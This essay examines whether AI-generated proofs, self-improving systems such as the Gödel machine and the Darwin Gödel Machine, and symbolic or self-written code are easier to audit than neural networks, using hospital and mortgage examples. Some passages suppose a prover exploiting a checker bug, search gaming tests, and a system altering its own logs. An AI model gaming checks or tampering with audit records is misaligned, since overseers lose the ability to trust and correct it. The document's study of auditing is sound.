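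Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, had not yet understood its proof when it came out. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes the proof anyway because it has a Lean certificate and experts had gone over it.

Many AI proofs are much harder to read. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Some had Lean certificates, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that almost nobody had understood any of the results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". To get one of its claims, she had a model combine statements from throughout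 the text.

Readable versions of some of these results followed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians spent the next weeks posting simpler and simpler proofs of one result, about the non-existence of certain irregularities in the prime numbers. Ben Green of Oxford got a version through conversations with OpenAI's model, and an undergraduate reduced the argument to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version of the proof, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main idea, fills in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

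So an unreadable proof may have a readable alternative, and AI can help find it. But these were famous problems that specialists competed to explain briefly, which doesn't happen with routine software such as a hospital's billing system.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the idea of proof to a program that rewrites itself. Its first software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a goal expressed as a number to maximise, called utility. As *2006* (2007) explains, it also contains a searcher that systematically produces pairs of a proof and a program *p*. The machine runs *p*, which rewrites its code, only after it has proved that

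expected utility if *p* runs now > expected utility if the search continues

The machine must prove that rewriting its code now is better than waiting, because a modest improvement might otherwise block a better one. Once it has this proof, the rewrite is the best choice available to it under its axioms, so Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* calls such a rewrite "globally optimal". The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

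An auditor of such a machine could read the axioms and the goal instead of the rewritten code, but nobody has built a practical version. One obstacle is proving that a change is useful. The DGM edit discussed earlier lets an agent replace a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once. It is easy to prove that this command never changes two places at once, but proving that it helps the agent solve more tasks would require axioms about what the LLM will write and which tasks people will bring. The DGM therefore relies on trials.

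The proof search is another obstacle because it is efficient only in a theoretical sense that ignores constant factors, which could be astronomically large. Replacing the searcher also raises a logical difficulty. The machine may have to rely on whatever the new searcher proves, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own axioms are consistent.

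Schmidhuber acknowledges in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the machine can use a speed-up only if its value is provable. He argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true, but people often find changes that work even though nobody can prove they will, and so did the DGM.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) asks only for proof that a system is acceptably safe, not that it is the best possible. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to supply this evidence, as builders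 of other safety-critical systems do.

One objection is that the proofs are too hard to produce, especially for large neural networks, because existing methods have mostly handled small networks and narrow properties. This objection is weaker than it was in 2024, since agents can now produce proofs in days that would have taken people years. It is also much easier to prove things about a program that a system has written for itself in an ordinary language than about a network's weights.

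Faster provers do less to answer the objection about the world model. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the pneumonia function from the first section doesn't turn away patients who are likely to die. The proof needs a model of who is likely to die. A model fitted to the hospital's records would include the misleading pattern about asthma, and the developer could use it to write a valid proof that sending patients with asthma home is safe. The kernel would accept the proof because every step follows from the assumptions.

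Defenders can reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that a guarantee for a narrow system, such as a power grid controller, needs only a narrow model. That seems right when engineers already understand the machinery's physics, but it helps less with an assistant that deals with people.

### Why agents are harder than theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in two lines because mathematicians had agreed on its exact meaning long before anyone proved it. A coding agent usually works from a sentence or two written by someone who has not thought through every case. No formal text captures everything that person would object to, a problem called the specification gap.

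Some parts of good behaviour have exact definitions. Engineers can state, and sometimes prove, that an agent never writes outside one folder or never sends a payment without a person's approval. An agent that follows both rules could still delete the only copy of a customer's notes, or make a payment that the person approved because the description was misleading. The rule "don't mislead the user" has no definition that a kernel could check.

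Most developers therefore rely on tests. They can test a small enough program on every possible input, as Langdon did with the 64 inputs of his multiplexer. But a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

Passing tests on a sample of inputs is good evidence that a program works if its author wasn't aiming at those particular tests. The evidence is weaker when a system searches for programs that pass. Suppose a wrong program has one chance in a thousand of passing a set of tests. The tests will almost certainly catch a single wrong program written by a person, but if a system generates 10,000 wrong programs and keeps whatever passes, about ten will survive. This kind of overfitting occurred in EvoTrace, where some contest programs improved on public scores and got worse on hidden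 ones. Hidden tests help until their results start to guide the search too.

Proofs resist this kind of selection, since no number of attempts makes a false statement provable. But a search can find gaps in the specification or faults in the checking tools, just as it finds gaps in tests. Trail of Bits found the Lean bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and a prover rewarded for every accepted proof might come across a similar bug and use it. So several independent checkers and a short list of permitted axioms are worth the trouble even when nobody suspects the prover.

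### What a reader notices

Reading is a poor way to check 13 million lines, but a reader can raise a question that no specification contains. Suppose a hospital proves that the pneumonia function always returns an answer, admits everyone aged 80 or over, and treats patients with the same age and asthma status alike. A team could easily mistake these proofs for a thorough check.

A doctor who reads the five lines may ask why one of them subtracts 3 for asthma. The hospital can then add a requirement that if the function admits a patient without asthma, it also admits a patient of the same age with asthma. A checker would reject the current function, which violates this requirement for every age from 50 to 79. It could also check every later version against the requirement without anyone reading the code again.

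## Are self-improving symbolic systems easier to audit?

The hospital's rule was short and written in ordinary code, so a doctor could object to its line about asthma. Since the early 2010s, some researchers worried about advanced AI have hoped that auditors could question a whole AI system this way if developers built it from rules or programs instead of neural networks.

### From mortgages to a model of the world

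In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm isn't given applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants has been falling. It may be nearly impossible to find out why if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached), an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses, which can stand in for race.

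Suppose the bank's system had written this function:

```python
def approve(applicant):
    if applicant["postcode"] in RISKY_AREAS:
        return applicant["income"] > 90_000
    return applicant["income"] > 45_000
```

If a program is readable, an auditor can see within seconds that it requires twice the income from applicants in some postcodes. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky grouped evolved programs with neural networks as hard to inspect, and the enormous program trees in Langdon's experiments suggest they were right.

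Yudkowsky complained in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI, meaning the tables of numbers that hold a network's weights. 1a3orn (2023) writes in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that Yudkowsky and others have stated or strongly implied that researchers should therefore look for a more interpretable kind of AI. They have been less clear about what it would look like. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, pictures the ideal as a short, elegant program with careful comments.

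Some researchers are building systems like this. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys methods that learn programs from data, often with neural networks as components. In June 2026, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) announced a talk on AI systems whose code comes partly from engineers, partly from data and partly from descriptions in ordinary language. The announcement lists modular design, debugging and testing among these systems' advantages over neural networks.

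The most ambitious version of this hope is in *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025), which proposes a "world-model", a store of knowledge about how the world works, with no agent attached to act on it. The world-model would be written in a symbolic language and have a clear hierarchy, so that readers could find what they needed. Ruthenis expects that reading it would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

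Ruthenis wants to do this by compression. A good compressor stores shared information only once, so it would describe wheels in general instead of repeating the description for every car. Ruthenis would measure the length of the result in a language people can read, such as Python. Including an opaque neural network would then add a lot of length, because every one of its weights would count. If some other language were better suited to describing the world, the compressor would first have to define that language in Python. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition would proceed in steps simple enough for people to follow.

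The plan is still mostly theory. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for one of its three subproblems, automatically finding suitable datasets to learn from. A commenter who works on program induction thought that success would require revolutionizing that field or even solving it completely. Ruthenis replied that the point was to use different tools, much as people reached 120 km/h by building cars rather than breeding faster horses.

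### Five premises

To get from readable text to an easier audit, the argument needs all of these premises:

1. People can inspect the notation.
2. The parts of the text mean something to them.
3. This stays true as the system grows and revises itself.
4. The text contains what determines the system's behaviour.
5. Reading it reveals what an auditor needs to know.

The mortgage function is only partly legible. Anyone who knows Python can inspect it, and "postcode" has a clear meaning. But the system made up the name `RISKY_AREAS`, the list itself is in another file, and neither the name nor the list shows who lives in those areas.

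### Weights are open to inspection too

Anyone with a network's file can read every weight and redo the arithmetic. 1a3orn argues that, of the known ways to build general intelligence, large matrices are by far the easiest to understand. A brain-like network whose units fire at different moments would be harder to follow, and just reading the connection strengths in a physical imitation of neurons could be a massive job.

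The boundary between neural networks and programs is also not sharp. Mathematicians can convert a common type of neural network into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, though the tree may be astronomically large. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) sets out the hypothesis that deep learning performs something like program synthesis. If so, a trained network already contains a program, but not one written out as text.

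Defenders of symbolic systems reply that the notation matters because of how it restricts the system. Wentworth questioned their advantage in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), and one commenter answered that a Bayesian network produces its outputs through a known inference procedure. That leaves less room for unexpected computation, so an auditor has less to inspect. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

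In the same discussion, Darmani, a program synthesis researcher, cited as an example work by Osbert Bastani that approximates an opaque model with a decision tree. Another reader objected that if a tree imitated a model like GPT-3, people could trace any single decision but would still struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation. Darmani said that being able to trace decisions was a clear advantage over neural networks, and that the same criticism applies to any large software system.

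Both points are sound, because following a program is different from predicting it. An auditor handling one applicant's complaint may only need to follow that decision, while one approving the system for a whole country needs to predict its decisions. In either case, the bank would have to use the tree itself to make decisions. If the tree only approximates a network that the bank still runs, the two may disagree on exactly the applicants who complain.

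### How much of the meaning is in the labels

Wentworth's argument starts from a small model of a kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. It looks very easy to interpret. But the same mathematics could describe something else entirely:

| Sidewalk model | Sleep model |
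|---|---|
| Season | Season |
| Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| Rain | Exercise |
| Wet sidewalk | Sleep quality |
| Slippery sidewalk | Next day's productivity |

The software would work the same way if its labels were random strings. Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean connecting its internal parts to things in the world. One can therefore test whether a model is interpretable by removing the labels and seeing whether people can work out the meanings again, which applies McDermott's test for wishful names to a whole model. Wentworth thinks recovering the meanings would be as hard as working out what a neuron in a network represents. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks became dominant, since they at least don't come with reassuring labels.

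Ash Gray, another commenter, separated two questions that this argument combines. The first is how a model's internal parts produce its output, which is much clearer in a decision tree than in a network. The second is whether the labels correspond to the real things they name, and in this respect decision trees and networks may be more alike.

Alex Khripin added that labels in traditional software often have a simple, known source. "Season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. A neural network might learn to override the sensor when other evidence contradicts it. That could make the network more accurate, but it would be harder to say what "sprinkler" means.

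The two also disagreed about a crude program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Khripin called it interpretable, because anyone reading it can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, because it detects green pixels rather than trees. Khripin's sense is more useful for an audit, because an auditor can work with an inaccurate label like "tree detector" if she can see from the code that it is inaccurate.

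Wentworth's objection is fairly weak against labels from known sources. In the mortgage function, `postcode` comes from a form the applicant filled in, which an auditor can check. The objection is much stronger against `RISKY_AREAS`, which could equally be a list of places with high default rates, places with few past customers, or places where an earlier manager refused to lend.

Designers can avoid some of this by choosing meaningful building blocks before the learning starts. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who posts as xuan and has studied probabilistic programming at MIT, distinguishes interpretable structure from interpretable names. In one system Tan cites, learned programs describe how a quantity changes over time, using parts that stand for patterns such as a repeating cycle, a steady trend or a sudden change. A reader can see whether a learned program contains a cycle because a person defined what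 a cycle was. This works as long as people can list the useful parts in advance.

### Billions of nodes in any notation

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with much of Wentworth's post but thought its title went too far. If a symbolic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the symbolic model is still a thousand times smaller, but nobody can understand either. Byrnes expects that a symbolic system with human-level knowledge would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections that it had inferred from data.

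Labels would not solve this. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take almost 32 years without a break. In a reply to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined converting a large network into a Bayesian network with a few paragraphs of accurate description for every node. He guessed that this alone would close 0.1% to 0.5% of the gap between current understanding and what people would need before trusting such a system with critical decisions.

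1a3orn reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what the models learn about. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent whatever people write about, including things that never existed. So 1a3orn predicts that any system matching GPT-4 at this task would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its components. But researchers have made progress in interpreting neural networks. By 2023 they had found neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn worries that talk of easier alternatives distracts people from this work.

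Tan gave the pessimists examples of large symbolic models that people can use and at least partly understand, including the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one understands all of Unity, but engineers can find and repair the part that handles collisions. However, people designed these programs, and Tan acknowledged that program synthesis was only beginning to reproduce that ability. Byrnes replied that he wanted to discuss the possibility that neither symbolic systems nor neural networks would be interpretable by the time they reached human-level intelligence. Earlier in the exchange, he had accepted that a small learned model could be readable, but worried that this would not hold for one that also encoded when to try a particular inequality in a math problem. He had also asked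 how anyone would label the physicist Edward Witten's intuitions in English.

Coding agents have since removed one reason for doubt by writing software on the scale of Tan's examples, as in OpenAI's million-line repository. But such software covers areas that people had already divided into files, users and payments, so it provides little evidence about Witten's intuitions.

There is also some direct evidence that legibility doesn't depend only on the domain. An engineer can tell from Google's scheduling formula how it will treat a new kind of job, which wouldn't be possible with a neural network. People could follow Shapiro's nine small chess trees, unlike the large ones that ID3 produced alone. Both domains were narrow, and in the chess example people supplied the structure. So notation and structure can matter a great deal for a system with a limited job, even if 1a3orn is right about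 one that has learned from nearly everything people have written.

### Legg's theorem

Several people in these discussions appeal to a mathematical result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) that limits how simple a powerful predictor can be. A predictor is a program that takes the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

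The proof uses a program that makes any given predictor fail:

```python
def spoil(predict):
    seen = []
    while True:
        bit = 1 - predict(seen)
        seen.append(bit)
        yield bit
```

The program gets a guess from the predictor, outputs the opposite digit (`yield` outputs a value and lets the loop continue), and repeats. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the output is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every digit of this simple pattern wrong.

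Now suppose that a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most *n*, and let ω be the sequence that spoils it. The program for ω consists of *p* and the few lines above, so if *c* is the length of those lines,

*K*(ω) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*

But *p* never learns ω, so ω can't be one of the sequences with a complexity of at most *n*. Its complexity must be greater than *n*, and therefore

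*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time.

The theorem is about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. Legg also proves that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence has a million random digits followed by endless 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. An AI system only has to cope with our world, not every possible sequence, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how complex the system must be.

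The theorem is also about length, not organisation. When a commenter cited it as an objection to the world-model plan, Ruthenis compared such a model to Wikipedia, which is far too large for anyone to hold in mind but easy to use because readers look up only what they want.

Legg's own construction, a predictor nearly as short as the theorem allows, illustrates the difference. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, waits until *h* of them have produced enough digits, and copies one that agrees with the sequence so far. Here *h* is the number of those programs that produce digits forever. The method can be described in a paragraph, and nearly all the complexity is in *h*, which takes about *n* bits to write down. The predictor is about as well organised as a program can be, but a reader who understands its method completely still has no practical way to check that *h* is correct,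 or to find the next guess except by running the program.

Legg's theorem is compatible with the modular text that Ruthenis hopes for, but people may still be unable to predict what a system with modular text will do. Legg also shows that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, attempts to analyse powerful predictors run into Gödel's incompleteness results. That limits what mathematics can prove about their power in general, but an auditor may need only a narrower fact, such as that a system never makes a payment without approval.

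### A short program that rewrites itself

Wyeth thinks that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He calls the argument intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, which includes Legg's theorem and the fact that a file that can't be compressed further looks random. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that has learned a great deal should look random to outsiders.

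He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which says that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter sketched one way this can happen, in which the faster program replaces a long calculation with a stored answer, possibly one that no general method could have found. For example, a line might treat a certain calculation as never ending without showing how anyone could know that, so a reader could not learn why the program is correct.

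Wyeth and Ruthenis both expect powerful systems to compress what they know, but Wyeth expects the result to look like noise, while Ruthenis expects it to read like a textbook. They disagree about whether the shortest description of the world comes in pieces that a person can learn one at a time. DreamCoder is modest evidence for Ruthenis, since its search for compact programs led it to vector arithmetic and the inverse-square law, which physicists had independently found useful. Massalin's sign function is evidence for Wyeth, because its shortest form uses one carry bit for several purposes.

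Ruthenis expects some "code-golfing" (making a program as short as possible at the expense of clarity) and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it. Those adjustments would have to reward something other than shortness, because the obscure version of a Python program is often shorter than the clear one.

The code of today's self-modifying agents has not become unreadable. After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits were ordinary features written in plain Python, and harnesses tend to become cluttered rather than compressed. But these agents don't modify their language models, which had already gone through the change that Wyeth describes. Developers trained those models with fairly simple algorithms, which produced billions of unreadable numbers.

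### Is it in the source code that tires are black?

In a reply to Wyeth, Byrnes asked whether the source code of an advanced AI would include facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, people would have to write down everything the system knew, and the code would be horribly complicated because the world is. If it didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

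This is a serious problem for the premise that the text contains what determines behaviour. The mortgage function has a smaller version of the same problem, because the system could replace every postcode in `RISKY_AREAS` without changing the function's four lines. An auditor who approved only the code would have approved any list the system might write later. The problem is worse when the code calls an opaque model, as the agents' harnesses do.

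A self-improving system might be easier to audit if its learning algorithm stored what it learns in a known format, with each concept in a separate record that shows its uses. Even with a billion records, a reader could look up the one on tires. The list of postcodes already has this form, and an auditor can read it. It is much less clear that a system could store skills such as judging a face or a tone of voice in records that people could use.

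Another answer is to make only the goals readable and let the knowledge stay opaque. Most people would accept that they can't follow everything an advanced system knows about chemistry if they could confirm what it was trying to do. But goals refer to things in the world, so reading a goal doesn't show how the system interprets it or what it will do to achieve it. "Lend to people who will repay" is readable, and the postcode rule may serve it well. "Treat applicants fairly" sounds safer, but the auditor would have to look in the opaque part to find out what the system counts as fair. Wyeth likewise doubts that a simpler algorithm makes it easier to determine what a system is optimising.

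### Building systems that people can check

Suppose that a text is clear, well labelled and complete. An auditor may still be unable to get the answer she needs from it. Take this loop, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

A program may be easy to read even though an auditor can't tell whether it will ever finish. One example is a program with a loop that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the loop goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture is that it reaches 1 from every positive whole number, and mathematicians tried for decades to settle the question without success.

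Some participants in these debates conclude that developers should restrict how they build a system instead of trying to secure it afterwards. Engineers who need secure software choose languages and patterns that make its properties easy to prove, because proving them for an arbitrary program is much harder. Developers could likewise require an AI system to write its programs in a language where every loop has a fixed maximum number of iterations. Every program would then finish, and nobody would have to solve a problem like the Collatz conjecture to prove that it does.

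This seems the best reply to the objections about size and self-modification, because a restriction can also apply to every later version. But according to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a light push towards an interpretable form leaves a learned system almost as messy as before, while a push strong enough to help can make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, and searching for symbolic programs is even less efficient. Ruthenis accepts that symbolic methods are a bad way to learn and wants a process that works in some other way but produces a symbolic result. That would avoid the inefficiency if it worked, but a readable version of a system could exist without anyone being able to find it.

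Restricting the language also cannot supply facts that were never in the program. The mortgage function always finishes, and an auditor can prove exactly which incomes it accepts. But whether it discriminates depends on who lives in the risky areas and how they came to live there, so the auditor also needs census data and the history of those areas.

### Code by machines, code by people, and weights

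An auditor rarely gets to compare a self-written program with an ideal one. The realistic alternatives are a program that people wrote or a neural network:

| Auditor's task | Self-written code | Human-written code | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant part | Search by name, though the system may have chosen a misleading one | Search by name, with the same risk | Experiments to find out which internal signals matter |
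| Trace one decision | Line by line, until the code calls a model | The same | Number by number, but the steps have no stated meaning |
| Learn why a part exists | Logs, or a model's explanation that may be wrong | Records, or the author if she is available and remembers | The training data and the training goal, which explain little about any one part |
| See what an update changed | A list of changed lines | The same | Often a small change to nearly every number |
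| Test one part alone | Usually possible if the code has separate functions | The same | Possible, but researchers must first identify the part |
| Read all of it | Soon impractical, because agents write so fast | Impractical for large systems | Possible only as a list of numbers |

Code that a system writes for itself differs much less from human-written code than either does from a neural network's weights. Programs that agents extend by themselves are more tangled than typical human projects, but they are still text in the same notation. The larger disadvantage of self-written code is that an auditor may have no author to question. Human authors can also be wrong about their own programs, but an auditor can ask them what they meant, and a court can make them answer.

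Neural networks are easier to audit than large programs in one respect. A large program has thousands of functions that each do something different, while a network repeats a few kinds of operation throughout. A method that identifies concepts in one layer therefore has a good chance of working in others, and researchers can automate it.

Self-written code is clearly easier to work with than weights when an auditor suspects a specific fault. The advantage is much smaller if she has to rule out every serious fault in a million lines, because she can't read them all and no single method covers them.

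### What an auditor can do with text

An auditor who can't read a whole program can still compare versions. Suppose the bank's system revises one line:

```diff
-    if applicant["postcode"] in RISKY_AREAS:
+    if applicant["postcode"] in RISKY_AREAS or applicant["years_here"] < 2:
```

People who moved within the last two years now need an income above 90,000 wherever they live. The change affects only recent movers outside the listed areas who earn more than 45,000 but no more than 90,000, and the auditor can ask the bank who they are. If the bank had retrained a neural network instead, she would have had to find this group by comparing the two versions' decisions.

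She can also search the program. A search for "race" finds nothing, which is the bank's defence, but a search for "postcode" finds every line that mentions it. If the program copies the postcode into a variable called `area`, a simple search will miss the later uses, but standard tools can follow a value from one variable to another. They aren't much help once the value enters a neural network, and somebody still has to think of searching for postcodes.

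Reading the program also helps the auditor test its parts separately. She can give `approve` pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode. She could do the same with a neural network, but she would have to guess which pairs to try. If one pair had incomes of 40,000 and another had incomes of 100,000, she would find no difference within either pair, because the function rejects both applicants in the first and accepts both in the second. By reading the function, she can see that she should test incomes between 45,000 and 90,000.

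By reading a program's text, people can even work out how it will behave in situations that nobody can test yet. Khripin gives the example of networking software that handles an error code the operating system defines but can't yet produce. When the vendor announces that the feature now works, an engineer can read the relevant lines and check whether the software will respond correctly.

Finally, an auditor can use a program's earlier versions. If the bank kept them all, she can find the one in which `RISKY_AREAS` first appeared, read the log from that day, and run the versions before and after it on the same applications. A developer can also keep old copies of a network, but they don't show which part changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a similar use of its archive. But the auditor should first check that the bank's system can't alter its own saved versions or logs.
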